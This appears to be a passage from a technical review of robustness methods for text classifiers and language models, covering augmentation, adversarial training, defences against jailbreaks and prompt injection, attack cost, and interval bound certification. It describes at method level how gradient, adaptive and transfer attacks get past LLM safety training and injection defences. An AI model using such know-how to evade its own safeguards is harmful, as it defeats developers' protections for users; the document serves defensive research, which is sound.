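Jia and colleagues note that augmentation had worked in earlier studies with narrow perturbation sets. When the set is small, developers can use all of it instead of a sample. With one synonym change allowed, no SST test sentence has more than 49 versions, including the original. A developer could train on every version of such sentences, then run the finished classifier on every version of a new one. This exhaustive check would provide the guarantee, but augmentation might well be enough for most texts to pass.

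An attacker who can change only one word still has many options if the replacement can be anything. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) addresses this case, in part with augmentation that replaces a random word with another from the classifier's vocabulary. These random replacements can sometimes flip the label because many words can do so. They don't defend against words outside the vocabulary, so the method adds a separate kind of augmentation for those. It also fills half of each training batch with substitutions chosen using gradients.

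Augmentation also suits cases where nobody chooses the text to cause an error. If typos are accidental and the training noise resembles them, reducing the average loss is the right goal. The 2021 survey reports good improvements in classifiers from adding common spelling mistakes to the training data, and suggests this method for texts from social networks.

### Augmentation for language models

Researchers now apply the same idea to the prompts of large language models. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on randomly altered instructions, with changes such as misspellings and deleted or shuffled words. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with every test instruction altered. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72.8 per cent after training only on altered instructions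 and 71.4 per cent after training on clean ones. The other three models gained half a point or less.

Some of the larger gains from training on altered instructions only reversed a loss caused by training on clean ones. On the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks, again with every instruction altered, the smallest model scored 54.9 per cent before any of this training, 50.6 after training on clean instructions, and 54.8 after training with half of the instructions altered. All of these scores are averages over random alterations, and Alajrami and colleagues did not search for the worst one.

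Two studies from 2026 also offer limited evidence about the worst case. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned six models on 13 kinds of altered data, but tested each only on clean data and on alterations at the same level as in training, such as word changes, so its results don't show whether training on one level protects against another. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, trace part of the problem to a systematic shift that altered prompts cause, on average, in the outputs of a network's components. They correct the shift with light fine-tuning and offer a certificate, but it covers random alterations, so it gives no assurance about a prompt chosen to do harm.

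Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, measured the worst case separately, though only over ten paraphrases of each of 100 requests. They scored the answers of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a reward model, a network trained to rate answers, and found that the best score for a request could be twice the worst. The most harmful paraphrases also tended to be unusually far from the original request in the model's internal representation, although distance correlated only modestly with lost quality (0.36). Fu and Barez point out that a developer who asks a language model for paraphrases can hardly control this distance, so it is difficult to produce the worst ones for training.

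## Adversarial training and the attacks it does not see

Adversarial training replaces the random draws of data augmentation with a search. At each training step, the developer attacks the current network and trains it on the altered text that the attack finds. This would be the right training for worst-case robustness if the attack always found the worst version of a text, but in practice the version it finds may be far from the worst.

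### The objective and a single training step

Adversarial training tries to find the network weights θ that minimise

the average, over training texts x, of max ℓ_θ(x′) over all x′ in P(x).

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. In the inner problem, the attacker chooses the input change that maximizes the model's loss under its current weights. In the outer problem, the developer adjusts the weights to minimize that loss.

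Huang and colleagues used HotFlip, which chooses symbol swaps by gradient, to search for a damaging version of each training text with at most three changes. Each training step then adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the average of the network's losses on the original and the damaging version. The new weights can make a different version the worst one, so the search has to be repeated each time the text comes up.

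In principle, a developer who knew which version of each text had the highest loss could reduce the worst-case loss by training on that version alone. Barring ties, that version still has the highest loss after a tiny change to the weights, so the gradient of its loss is also the gradient of the maximum loss over all versions.

But the version x̂ that a search returns is just one member of the perturbation set, so

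ℓ(x̂) ≤ max ℓ(x′) over all x′ in P(x).

Adversarial training therefore minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss. Suppose the search returns a version with a loss of 0.3 but never tests another with a loss of 3.0, meaning the network gives the correct label a probability of only 5 per cent. The gradient comes entirely from the first version and the original. Training may reduce the loss on the first version to 0.05 and leave the other at 3.0, or even raise it. The developer would see the adversarial loss fall and have no sign that the other loss was still high.

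### What exhaustive testing found

Huang and colleagues checked HotFlip's results by testing every permitted version of each text. The table gives percentages, first for normal training, then for adversarial training. A text counts as fragile if the classifier labels the original correctly but mislabels at least one permitted version. The last column, calculated from the reported accuracies, gives the share of fragile texts for which HotFlip found a mislabeled version.

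| Texts and budget | Attack accuracy | Exhaustive accuracy | Fragile texts that HotFlip broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, three typos | 36.5 → 74.9 | 10.3 → 25.8 | 62 → 8 |
| SST, three synonyms | 71.3 → 76.8 | 69.8 → 74.6 | 90 → 79 |
| AG News, two typos | 75.4 → 85.5 | 65.1 → 81.6 | 58 → 56 |

Adversarial training can improve worst-case accuracy. It raised exhaustive accuracy in all three cases, by more than data augmentation did, and never lowered clean accuracy by as much as one point. On AG News, exhaustive accuracy rose by 16.5 points, more than attack accuracy did.

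With typos on SST, though, the HotFlip attack made the model look far more robust than it was. HotFlip failed to break about three quarters of the sentences, but only about a quarter were robust, so about two thirds of the sentences that survived had a damaging version that it missed.

Huang and colleagues link the size of this gap to the size of the perturbation set. That fits the SST results, where the gap between attack and exhaustive accuracy is 49.1 points for typos and 2.2 for synonyms, which allow far fewer versions of a sentence. But an AG News story with typos has many more versions than an SST sentence with synonyms, and the AG News gap is only 3.9 points. As with augmentation, the reason may be that two typos leave most of a news story intact.

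The last column of the table suggests another cause. HotFlip broke 62 per cent of the fragile SST sentences when the network had trained normally, but only 8 per cent after adversarial training against typos. On AG News, the share hardly changed. Adversarial training favours any change to the weights that makes the swaps HotFlip finds less harmful. The network may come to label the damaging versions correctly, or its gradients may merely change so that HotFlip ranks the damaging swaps low. Researchers have seen the second effect in image classifiers and call it gradient masking. It would explain the SST result, but Huang and colleagues didn't test for it.

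Some of the failures that HotFlip missed were simple. Huang and colleagues print four from SST, each of which changes a single word or character: "provides" to "gives", "loudly" to "aloud", "seen" to "sern" and "your" to "tour". An SST sentence has at most 205 versions with one typo, so trying them all would have found the last two. The structure of the SST networks also limits how changes can interact. Each filter covers five neighbouring symbols, and only an average and a linear layer follow the ReLU units. Two changes more than four positions apart therefore never share a filter window, so their effects on the margin add.

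This weakens the SST result as evidence against adversarial training in general. A better search might have found many of the damaging typos, and training on them might have closed much of the gap. The evidence also comes from only one attack, used for both training and testing, on networks with one convolutional layer of 100 filters. However, the small gap for synonyms may understate the problem at larger budgets, because attack accuracy levels off as the budget grows while exhaustive testing continues to find new damaging versions.

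A better search takes more computation, and adversarial training repeats the search at every training step. SST has 67,349 training examples. If each had as many versions as the sentence about the million times, testing them all would take about 200 million runs of the network for one pass through the data. Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison. They argued that the strategies from computer vision rely on gradients and so don't extend to discrete changes, and they called attacks based on heuristic search slow. Their own genetic attack tests roughly 19,000 versions of a review, so running it inside the training loop would make training take thousands of times more computation.

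### Training on perturbed word vectors

The inner search takes much less computation if developers let the attacker change the word vectors instead of the words, because the attacker can then follow the gradient in small steps, as with images. An altered vector may not match any word, but developers can still train the network on it.

One way to limit such changes is to allow only weighted averages of the vectors of a word and its substitutes. These averages form the convex hull of the vectors, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Every real substitution is a point in the hull, so the highest loss over the hull is at least as high as the highest loss over real texts. If a developer could compute the highest loss over the hull and it was below ln 2, a two-label classifier would be provably robust on that text.

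Gradient ascent doesn't compute that maximum. It climbs until no small step raises the loss further, which may happen at a much lower peak. In the earlier example, changes A and B each raised the margin on their own but broke the classifier together. Let a and b run from 0, the original word, to 1, the substitute, with mixtures in between. The margin is then

1 + 0.2a + 0.1b − 1.8 max(0, a + b − 1).

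At the original text, raising either a or b increases the margin, so a gradient search for a lower margin stays at its starting point and returns a margin of 1.0, although the pair has a margin of −0.5. Starting from a random mixture would help, because half of all mixtures have a + b > 1, and from any of those the gradient leads to the damaging pair. But if the unit became active only when the values of ten changes added up to more than 9, only about one random start in 3.6 million would activate it.

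The search can also return a loss higher than that of any real text, because the hull contains mixtures that don't correspond to real text. Since the result may be above or below the true worst case, it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

Two methods from 2021 trained classifiers on mixtures inside this hull. Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC) searched for harmful mixtures and penalised those that spread their weight over many words, to keep the mixtures close to real substitutions. Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble was closer to data augmentation, because it drew mixtures at random and added them to the training data. Both methods aimed to improve resistance to attacks, but neither provided a proof of robustness.

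### Continuous adversarial training of language models

Since 2024, researchers have used adversarial training to make the safety training of large language models harder to break. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, whereas a robust classifier should keep its label when the input changes slightly.

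Attacks meant to draw out harmful answers have no fixed perturbation set. Nobody can list every prompt that might work, so researchers cannot compute an exhaustive accuracy to compare with an attack's result. They instead report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A rate of 10 per cent means that at most 90 per cent of the requests are safe, just as attack accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

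Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, set out the text and vector versions of the training side by side. In the text version, the developer searches for the wording that makes a harmful answer y most likely and trains the model to give a safe answer ỹ to it. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer keeps the wording and shifts the vector of each token, a word or piece of a word, by a distance of at most ε. Let E(x) be the vectors of the prompt and δ* the most harmful shift found. The adversarial part of the loss is

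−log [ p(ỹ | E(x) + δ*) / p(y | E(x) + δ*) ].

A second part of the loss covers ordinary instructions, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

This limit on the shift covers fewer real attacks than the convex hull does. A small ball around a token's vector may contain no other token, and a real attack can add tokens as well as replace them. So even the exact maximum loss over the ball would not bound the loss on real prompts.

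Fu and Wang explain why training on shifted vectors helps against text attacks in the case of linear transformers, a simplified kind of language model, on tasks where the model has to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. They prove an upper limit on the model's average error when an attacker alters the last examples, and this limit falls as the developer trains with a larger ε. The limit also depends on the singular values of the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions, so they add a penalty on the variance of these values. In tests on six language models and six attacks, they report a better balance between robustness and usefulness than CAT gives. The theorem is a reason to expect some protection, but it does not guarantee it for a particular prompt or a real language model.

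Later methods change either the search or the way the losses are combined. MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues published in 2025, combines attacks on the text with shifts of the vectors. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the search alone and give more weight to the training prompts with the highest adversarial losses. The core of their method, WARDEN, replaces the plain average of the losses L with

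τ log( average of exp(L/τ) ),

where a large τ gives nearly the plain average and a small τ nearly the maximum. With four losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.0, the plain average is 0.83. The formula gives 1.77 for τ = 1 and 2.72 for τ = 0.2. At τ = 1, the hardest prompt accounts for 86 per cent of the total weight instead of 25.

Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The largest gains came where the original method had left the model weak. For the Mistral model trained with CAPO, a variant of CAT that uses no ordinary instructions, WARDEN cut the average success rate over four types of attack from 44.1 to 20.6 per cent. The average fell to zero for one version of Llama 3, but that version did well on only 65 per cent of harmless queries.

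The tests used only 40 harmful requests because strong attacks take a lot of compute. An attack that works on 7 per cent of requests would still fail on all 40 about one time in 20, so a measured rate of zero does not rule out a weakness. WARDEN also has the basic problem of adversarial training. If the search finds a loss of only 0.3 on a prompt whose true maximum is 3.0, the method gives that prompt little weight because it appears easy.

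### When the test attack changes

Hu and colleagues tested several of these training methods on 100 harmful requests, using five attacks. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the results depended heavily on the attack.

| Training method | Success of a gradient-based text attack | Success of the five attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 88 |
| MixAT | 4 | 77 |
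| Distributional adversarial training | 8 | 36 |

In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the five attacks succeeds. For CAT and MixAT, nearly all the broken requests are due to one attack, which generates varied and natural-sounding prompts. It broke the CAT model on 88 requests, while the other four attacks broke it on at most 13 each. This resembles the SST result for typos, where good protection against one search came with poor protection against versions that search could not reach.

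Hu and colleagues trace the failure to a gap in the training data. CAT searches for harmful changes close to each training prompt, but the prompts cover only a small share of the ways people might phrase a request. Their method, distributional adversarial training, uses a second language model to generate more varied prompts and then applies CAT to them. The main experiments used 1,600 generated prompts, 16 for each harmful behaviour. When the researchers increased the number per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 54 to 22 per cent.

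Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on the remaining error. If the worst-case loss near any prompt never exceeds M in absolute value, and the probability distributions of generated and real prompts are at most ε apart on average, then the average worst-case loss on generated prompts is within 2Mε of that on real prompts. But they do not measure ε for real prompts, and the theorem assumes the true worst-case loss near each prompt, which gradient search can underestimate.

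Two cautions apply to the figure of 36 per cent. The attack that does most damage to the other models uses the same kind of generator that supplied this model's new training prompts, so it was hardly new to this model. Hu and colleagues also describe the combined result as a lower bound on robustness, but it is an upper bound, because at least 36 requests are unsafe and a sixth attack might break some of the other 64.

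Training a model against one kind of attack can coincide with greater weakness to another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with a version whose developers had given it extra safety training on harmful prompts in natural language. An attack that rewrites prompts in natural language succeeded within ten steps 98 per cent of the time against the original and 75 per cent against the safety-trained version. But the success rate of a gradient-based attack, which produces unnatural strings of tokens, rose from 36 to 67 per cent. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that such strings fall outside the range of prompts used in the safety training. They also cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences and broke them with success rates above 90 per cent, although the original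 papers had reported rates near zero.

### Searching in text after all

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) deals with prompt injection, an attack on real text in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other document that a language model processes for its user. The model should carry out the user's request and ignore the hidden instructions.

Chen and colleagues first tried a method that takes less computation, adding ten adjustable vectors to each training attack on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They placed the vectors in one of three ways and optimised them for either five or ten steps. None of the six configurations beat ordinary training on fixed text attacks. Fixed test attacks succeeded between 2.2 and 7.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent for the text-trained model. Ten steps gave lower success rates than five in every placement,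 but could seriously harm the model's other abilities. In one placement, the model scored 45.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, after training with five steps, but only 25.9 per cent with ten.

This is a negative result for six settings of one method, and the test that produced it is weak. Three adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's responses, broke the text-trained model in 84.6 to 95.1 per cent of cases, although its score of 1.8 per cent on the weaker test made it look almost safe. Chen and colleagues don't report adaptive attacks on the six vector-trained models, so their results don't show which of these models would best resist a determined attacker.

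Their main method runs a stronger text search during training. For each training example, an automated attacker tests 240 candidate injections against the current model, and the model trains on the most effective one. The developers ran the queries in parallel, and training the 8-billion-parameter model took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

They also changed the loss. The earlier defence used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another while staying close to a reference model. When the reference is the undefended model reading the injected text, training pulls the new model towards the behaviour it is meant to unlearn. The SecPO loss instead uses the undefended model's response to the same text without the injection, which is how an ideal defence would respond. The developer can compute this response because the clean text is available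 during training.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack, up to 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text attacks, DPO | 1.8% | 89.1% |
| Text search, DPO | not in the comparison | 29.2% |
| Text search, SecPO loss | 1.4% | 12.3% |

The first and last models perform almost the same under the fixed attacks but differ by 77 percentage points under the adaptive attack. The adaptive test attacks differ from the search used in training, so the gain extends to at least some attacks not used in training.

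Chen and colleagues then reused the injections to train Qwen3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters. The same adaptive attack succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time after training with the DPO loss and 13.3 per cent with the SecPO loss. The DPO rate was much higher than for the smaller model, perhaps partly because the search had found the injections by attacking that model rather than Qwen3.6. In a separate test on 80 tasks for AI agents, an adaptive attack with up to 800 attempts per task succeeded 7 times, compared with 63 times against the earlier defence. Chen and colleagues say that stronger attacks may defeat their model in future.

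### Robustness and the attacker's effort

An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 1 per cent after ten attempts and about 55 per cent after 800. Attempts also differ in how much computation they need. Some attacks reuse ready-made wordings, while others run the target model more than a hundred times to choose a single change.

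Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and computing a gradient adds about 4NL. For each attack, they plot the share of requests on which it succeeds against the average number of operations used, and find how many operations it needs to succeed on half of the requests.

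One study compared sizes of Qwen2.5, an open family of models, on 200 harmful requests. A gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation on the version with 7 billion parameters as on the one with 0.5 billion (399.7 trillion operations, up from 20.0 trillion). An attack that used ready-made wordings needed only 2.8 times as much (22.8 trillion, up from 8.2 trillion), and it still succeeded on 94 per cent of the requests to the larger model within ten steps.

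Most of the 20-fold rise in attack compute comes from running a larger model. By the formula that Ehghaghi and colleagues use, each step of the gradient-based attack takes about 14 times as much compute on a model with 14 times as many parameters, so the attack needed only about 1.4 times as many steps on the larger model. The rise still matters to an attacker with limited computing power.

An attacker can also save computation by preparing the attack on a small model and using it on a large one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this by transferring an attack from the 0.5-billion-parameter model to Qwen3-8B. It succeeded on 15 per cent of the requests, and more computation did not raise that share much.

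All these experiments allowed at most ten steps, and none of the attacks adapted to a particular defence. The curves show how much effort three known attacks need. Another attack may need less, just as the worst version of a text may be worse than any a search has found.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of adversarial training can answer that it works on much larger models than the early verification methods could handle. Huang and colleagues proved robustness only for shallow networks and wrote that verifying large models was still an open challenge. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters and found no noticeable loss of usefulness on nine benchmarks. For someone who must deploy such a model today, cutting successful attacks from 63 in 80 to 7 in 80 is very useful, even without a proof that the other 73 tasks are safe.

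They can also question whether a defence has to stop every attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, as in other areas of computer security. SecPO offers some evidence that adversarial training can do this. Successful attacks on the 27-billion-parameter model in the agent tasks cost an average of $34.90 each, compared with $5.92 against the earlier defence. These averages leave out failed attempts, so the difference in cost per success is larger.

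The reply is strong where attackers have small budgets and little to gain, but weaker where one success could cause serious harm or where attackers can share what they find. An attack that costs $35 to develop may cost almost nothing to copy if it works on other targets. A new method can also suddenly lower the cost of an attack. Testing the CAT model only with the gradient-based attack would have put its weakness at 4 per cent, but a different attack raised that figure to 88 per cent.

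Verification in the sense used so far is not a ready alternative for language models either. A proof must cover a set of inputs defined in advance, and the set of all prompts that might lead to a harmful answer has no such definition. For a classifier, fixed lists of synonyms or typos can define the set, so a developer can replace the search, which gives a lower bound on the true maximum, with a calculation that gives an upper bound.

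## Proving robustness with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) covers every permitted text with a single calculation. It starts with a lower and upper limit for each number in the word vectors, wide enough to include every substitute, and computes the resulting limits at each layer of the network. If the lower limit on the margin at the last layer is above zero, no permitted text can change the label.

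### A box around each word

Take a classifier so small that a single number represents each word, instead of the usual 300. In a two-word text, the first word has the value 1.0, and its two substitutes have the values 1.2 and 0.8. The second word has the value 0.5, and its one substitute has the value 0.3. The every-word rule therefore permits six texts. With x₁ and x₂ as the values of the two words, the network computes

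h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), margin = h₁ + h₂ − 1.

IBP first bounds x₁ within [0.8, 1.2] and x₂ within [0.3, 0.5]. These intervals also contain values, such as 0.93, that don't correspond to any word. The proof is still valid because the intervals include the values for every real text.

With longer vectors, Jia and colleagues did the same for each coordinate. If φ(w)ⱼ is the j-th number in the vector of word w, the limits for that coordinate are

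ℓⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ,

taken over the original word and its substitutes. Together these limits form a box, the smallest one with sides parallel to the axes that contains all the word's vectors. Drawing the boxes takes at most nine vectors per word, however many versions the text has.

### From one layer to the next

An affine layer computes weighted sums and adds constants. Such a sum is largest when every positive weight multiplies an upper limit and every negative weight a lower one. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule in a convenient form, using the centre μ of each interval and its radius r, which is half its width. For weights W and constants b, the new values are

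μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the weights without their signs.

In the example, x₁ has centre 1.0 and radius 0.2, and x₂ has centre 0.4 and radius 0.1. The sum x₁ + x₂ has centre 1.4 and radius 0.3, so it lies in [1.1, 1.7]. The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 0.6 and also radius 0.3, because radii add even in a subtraction, so it lies in [0.3, 0.9].

ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval and gets [max(0, ℓ), max(0, u)]. The same method works for other non-decreasing activation functions. An interval of [−0.2, 0.5] would become [0, 0.5], but both intervals in the example are positive and stay the same. The margin therefore lies between 1.1 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.4 and 1.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 1.6. The lower bound is positive, which certifies all six texts.

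The example is small enough to check by hand. Both units are active on every text, so the margin is 2x₁ − 1 regardless of the second word. Two of the six texts have a margin of 0.6, two have 1.0 and two have 1.4, all inside the interval. For a network of any size, the computed interval contains the margin of every allowed text, because each rule produces an interval that contains every value the layer can compute from inputs within their limits.

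IBP also deals with the trap that defeated greedy search, in which changes A and B each raised the margin but broke the classifier together. With a and b anywhere between 0 and 1, the margin was

1 + 0.2a + 0.1b − 1.8 max(0, a + b − 1).

The input to the ReLU unit lies in [−1, 1] and its output in [0, 1], so the margin lies in [−0.8, 1.3]. IBP correctly doesn't issue a certificate, since the damaging pair has a margin of −0.5. But it doesn't identify that pair, and no text has a margin as low as the lower bound of −0.8.

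### Products and softmax

Rules for bounding affine layers and increasing activation functions are enough for convolutional networks. Recurrent networks and attention also multiply computed values together, so Jia and colleagues derived additional rules.

The smallest and largest products of two intervals occur at their endpoints, so IBP multiplies the endpoints in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. For [−1, 2] and [3, 4], the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, which gives [−4, 8]. The LSTMs in their experiments, a type of recurrent network, use such products in gates that control how much of a stored value passes on to the next word. Attention scores are sums of products, so IBP computes an interval for each product and adds the intervals.

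Attention then turns the scores into weights with softmax. The weight for word c is largest when its own score is at the upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits:

exp(u_c) / [exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)], summed over the other words j.

A word's weight is smallest when its own score is at its lower limit and the other words' scores are at their upper limits. If two words each have a score in [0, 1], each weight lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. Each interval is exact on its own, but in the next layer IBP allows both weights to be 0.73 at once, even though they must add up to 1.

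### What the intervals leave out

If we change the −1 in the small classifier's margin to −1.5, the margins of the six texts fall to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the classifier is still robust. But IBP gives [−0.1, 1.1], so the check fails.

The lower limit combines the smallest value of h₁ with the smallest value of h₂. The first requires x₂ = 0.3 and the second x₂ = 0.5, so no text produces both. In the sum h₁ + h₂, the x₂ terms cancel, leaving 2x₁. But IBP computes the sum from the two intervals alone, and these don't record that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same input. More complex bounds track this cancellation but require more computation.

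How much precision IBP loses depends on how a network arranges its calculation. A network with the single unit h = max(0, x₁) and the margin 2h − 1.5 gives the same results on all six texts, and IBP bounds its margin within [0.1, 0.9] and certifies it. IBP can therefore certify one classifier but fail to certify another that behaves identically.

The problem can also arise when comparing labels. Huang and colleagues computed an interval for each logit and compared the lower limit for the correct label with the upper limits for its rivals. If the correct logit is h + 1 and the rival's is h, with h anywhere in [0, 2], the intervals [1, 3] and [0, 2] overlap even though the margin is always 1. An easy remedy here is to subtract one logit's weights from the other's before applying the affine rule, so that the shared h cancels.

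### Enclosing every word or only a few typos

One box per word suits the every-word rule of Jia and colleagues, because both the boxes and the rule allow any combination of substitutes. Separate boxes would be useless for Huang and colleagues, who allow at most δ changes, because the boxes would also include a sentence with every letter mistyped. The classifier could be certified only if it classified that sentence correctly too. Suppose a linear classifier takes a text of 100 letters and each typo lowers the margin by 0.1. Three typos lower it by 0.3, but separate boxes allow for a drop of 10.

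Huang and colleagues enclosed the permitted texts in a simplex, the counterpart of a triangle in higher dimensions. Let x be the list of all the numbers that represent the original text, and p₁, p₂ and so on the corresponding lists for texts with a single substitution. For a budget of one, the corners of the simplex are x and all the pₘ. For a larger budget, the researchers moved each corner δ times as far from the original, to

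x + δ(pₘ − x).

This stretched simplex contains every text within the budget. With δ = 2, a text that combines the first two substitutions is x + (p₁ − x) + (p₂ − x), if they affect different positions. That point is halfway between the corners x + 2(p₁ − x) and x + 2(p₂ − x). In general, a text with δ changes is the average of δ corners. If a text has fewer changes, the remaining weight goes to x.

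With up to three typos allowed, the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,952 versions, including the original, but its simplex has only 27 corners. Huang and colleagues passed each corner through the first layer and recorded each unit's lowest and highest values. They used ordinary intervals for the later layers.

Stretching loses some precision when substitutions differ in strength. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with a margin of 1.0, the two largest drops were 0.5 and 0.4, leaving a margin of 0.1. The simplex allows for twice the largest drop, or 1.0, which leaves no margin, so the proof fails.

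The budget also limits only the first layer. In the SST networks, each unit of that layer reads five neighbouring symbols, and the simplex allows three of them to change. The next layer's bounds allow all these units to reach their worst values together, even when they read different parts of the sentence. A certificate for three typos on these networks therefore covers many texts with far more typos, as long as no five neighbouring characters contain more than three. This guarantee is stronger than the budget requires, which makes it harder to obtain.

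### Why ordinary networks fail the check

Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1 per cent of the film reviews for their normally trained convolutional network. This figure alone is weak evidence about IBP, because the genetic attack broke the network on nearly all of the reviews. Huang and colleagues provide better evidence. Their exhaustive tests showed that a normally trained synonym classifier was robust on 69.8 per cent of SST sentences at a budget of three, yet they report that the intervals are too loose to verify most examples unless the network was trained for verification.

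Part of the reason is that many contributions within a large network cancel out. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves that, in networks made only of linear layers, the bounds at the start of training become looser relative to the true range as the network gets wider and deeper. Suppose an input feeds 100 hidden units, and each passes it on to the output with a random weight of +1 or −1. Most of the contributions cancel, so a change of 1 in the input typically moves the output by about 8. IBP ignores the signs and allows for a change of 100. Another layer of 100 such units would make the excess about ten times larger.

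*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for IBP on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. Huang and colleagues also expected looser bounds in deeper networks, and tested only shallow ones.

The intervals may also be too wide before they reach the first layer. Huang and colleagues suspected that the vectors of synonyms lay too far apart, so they replaced their standard GloVe word vectors with counter-fitted vectors, which place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. IBP could then verify up to 33.2 per cent more sentences. The largest gain came with normal training and a budget of one, so the choice of vectors can help even if the training objective stays the same. Attack accuracy and exhaustive accuracy also improved, while clean accuracy fell slightly.

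### Training a network to be provable

Certified training makes the bound itself part of the loss. For two labels, the cross-entropy loss at a margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), so the lowest margin that IBP allows gives an upper bound on the loss, B(x). If x̂ is the version that an attack finds,

ℓ(x̂) ≤ max ℓ(x′) ≤ B(x).

Adversarial training reduces a lower bound on the maximum loss, so the maximum itself can stay high. Certified training reduces an upper bound, which guarantees a small maximum if the bound becomes small. In the version of the small classifier that IBP could not certify, the worst text has a loss of 0.64, below the threshold of 0.69. The upper bound is 0.74, which is above the threshold, so certified training would keep lowering it until the proof succeeded.

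For each training text, Jia and colleagues minimised

(1 − κ) ℓ(x) + κ B(x),

where κ sets the weight of the bound. They used κ = 0.8 for film reviews and 0.5 for the sentence pairs of SNLI. Huang and colleagues gave the bound a final weight of 0.75, though in their paper κ stands for the other weight, the one on the normal loss. For more than two labels, they computed the bound by setting the correct logit to its lower limit and every other logit to its upper limit. IBP consists of ordinary arithmetic, so the usual training algorithm can compute how each network weight affects the bound and adjust it.

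The bound can fall because the classifier becomes more robust, or because the network reaches the same answers with less cancellation, as in the one-unit network above. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* finds that all the IBP-based training methods it tested make the intervals much tighter, while methods based on other bounds do not. This may explain why, in image classification, training with the crude intervals gives better certified accuracy than training with more precise bounds.

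Starting with full-width intervals can make training difficult, because an untrained network's bounds are very loose. Jia and colleagues therefore widened the intervals gradually, as earlier work on images had done, so that the network could adjust to each small increase. They multiplied the distance from the original word's value to each limit by a factor ε, which rose from 0 to 1 over the first 20 to 50 passes through the data. At ε = 0 the interval contains only the original word's value, and at ε = 1 it includes the values of all substitutes. In the small classifier with −1.5, IBP's lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 0.6ε, so the text is certified at ε = 0.5 but loses its certificate before ε reaches 1.

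### Which design choices mattered

Jia and colleagues gradually raised both κ and ε, and also tested fixing either or both at their final values from the start. The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, on 1,000 film reviews from their development set.

| Network | Both rise | ε fixed | κ fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 68.8 | 46.6 | 69.8 | 66.3 |
| Convolutional | 72.5 | 67.6 | 74.5 | 65.3 |
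| Recurrent | 62.5 | 43.7 | 63.0 | 62.0 |

Fixing ε while still raising κ gradually lowered certified accuracy by about 5 points for the convolutional network and about 20 for the other two. Fixing κ as well removed most of the 20-point loss. With κ fixed, widening the intervals gradually by raising ε improved certified accuracy by 9 points for the convolutional network, 3.5 for the average of word vectors and 1 for the recurrent network. When the intervals widened gradually, raising κ gradually as well did not help and may have done slight harm. Differences of a point or two could be chance in a sample of 1,000 reviews.

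Adding a layer after the word vectors had a larger effect. Jia and colleagues passed each standard word vector through this layer, which they trained with the rest of the network, and drew the boxes around the results. Without the layer, they could not train a convolutional network to more than 52.2 per cent certified accuracy on the development set, at least 20 points below the networks that had both the layer and a gradual schedule.

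A box fits some arrangements of vectors badly. Suppose a word and its substitutes have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them also contains (0, 2), which is far from all three. A layer that computes the sum and the difference of the two coordinates turns the vectors into (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0). The smallest box around these has zero width in the second coordinate.

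The order of the two steps matters. If the developer draws the box first and then applies the affine rule, the interval for the difference is [−2, 2], although the difference is zero for every real word. Jia and colleagues also tried this order and again got at most 52.2 per cent. The layer has to process each word separately because the boxes must be in place before the network combines information from different words.

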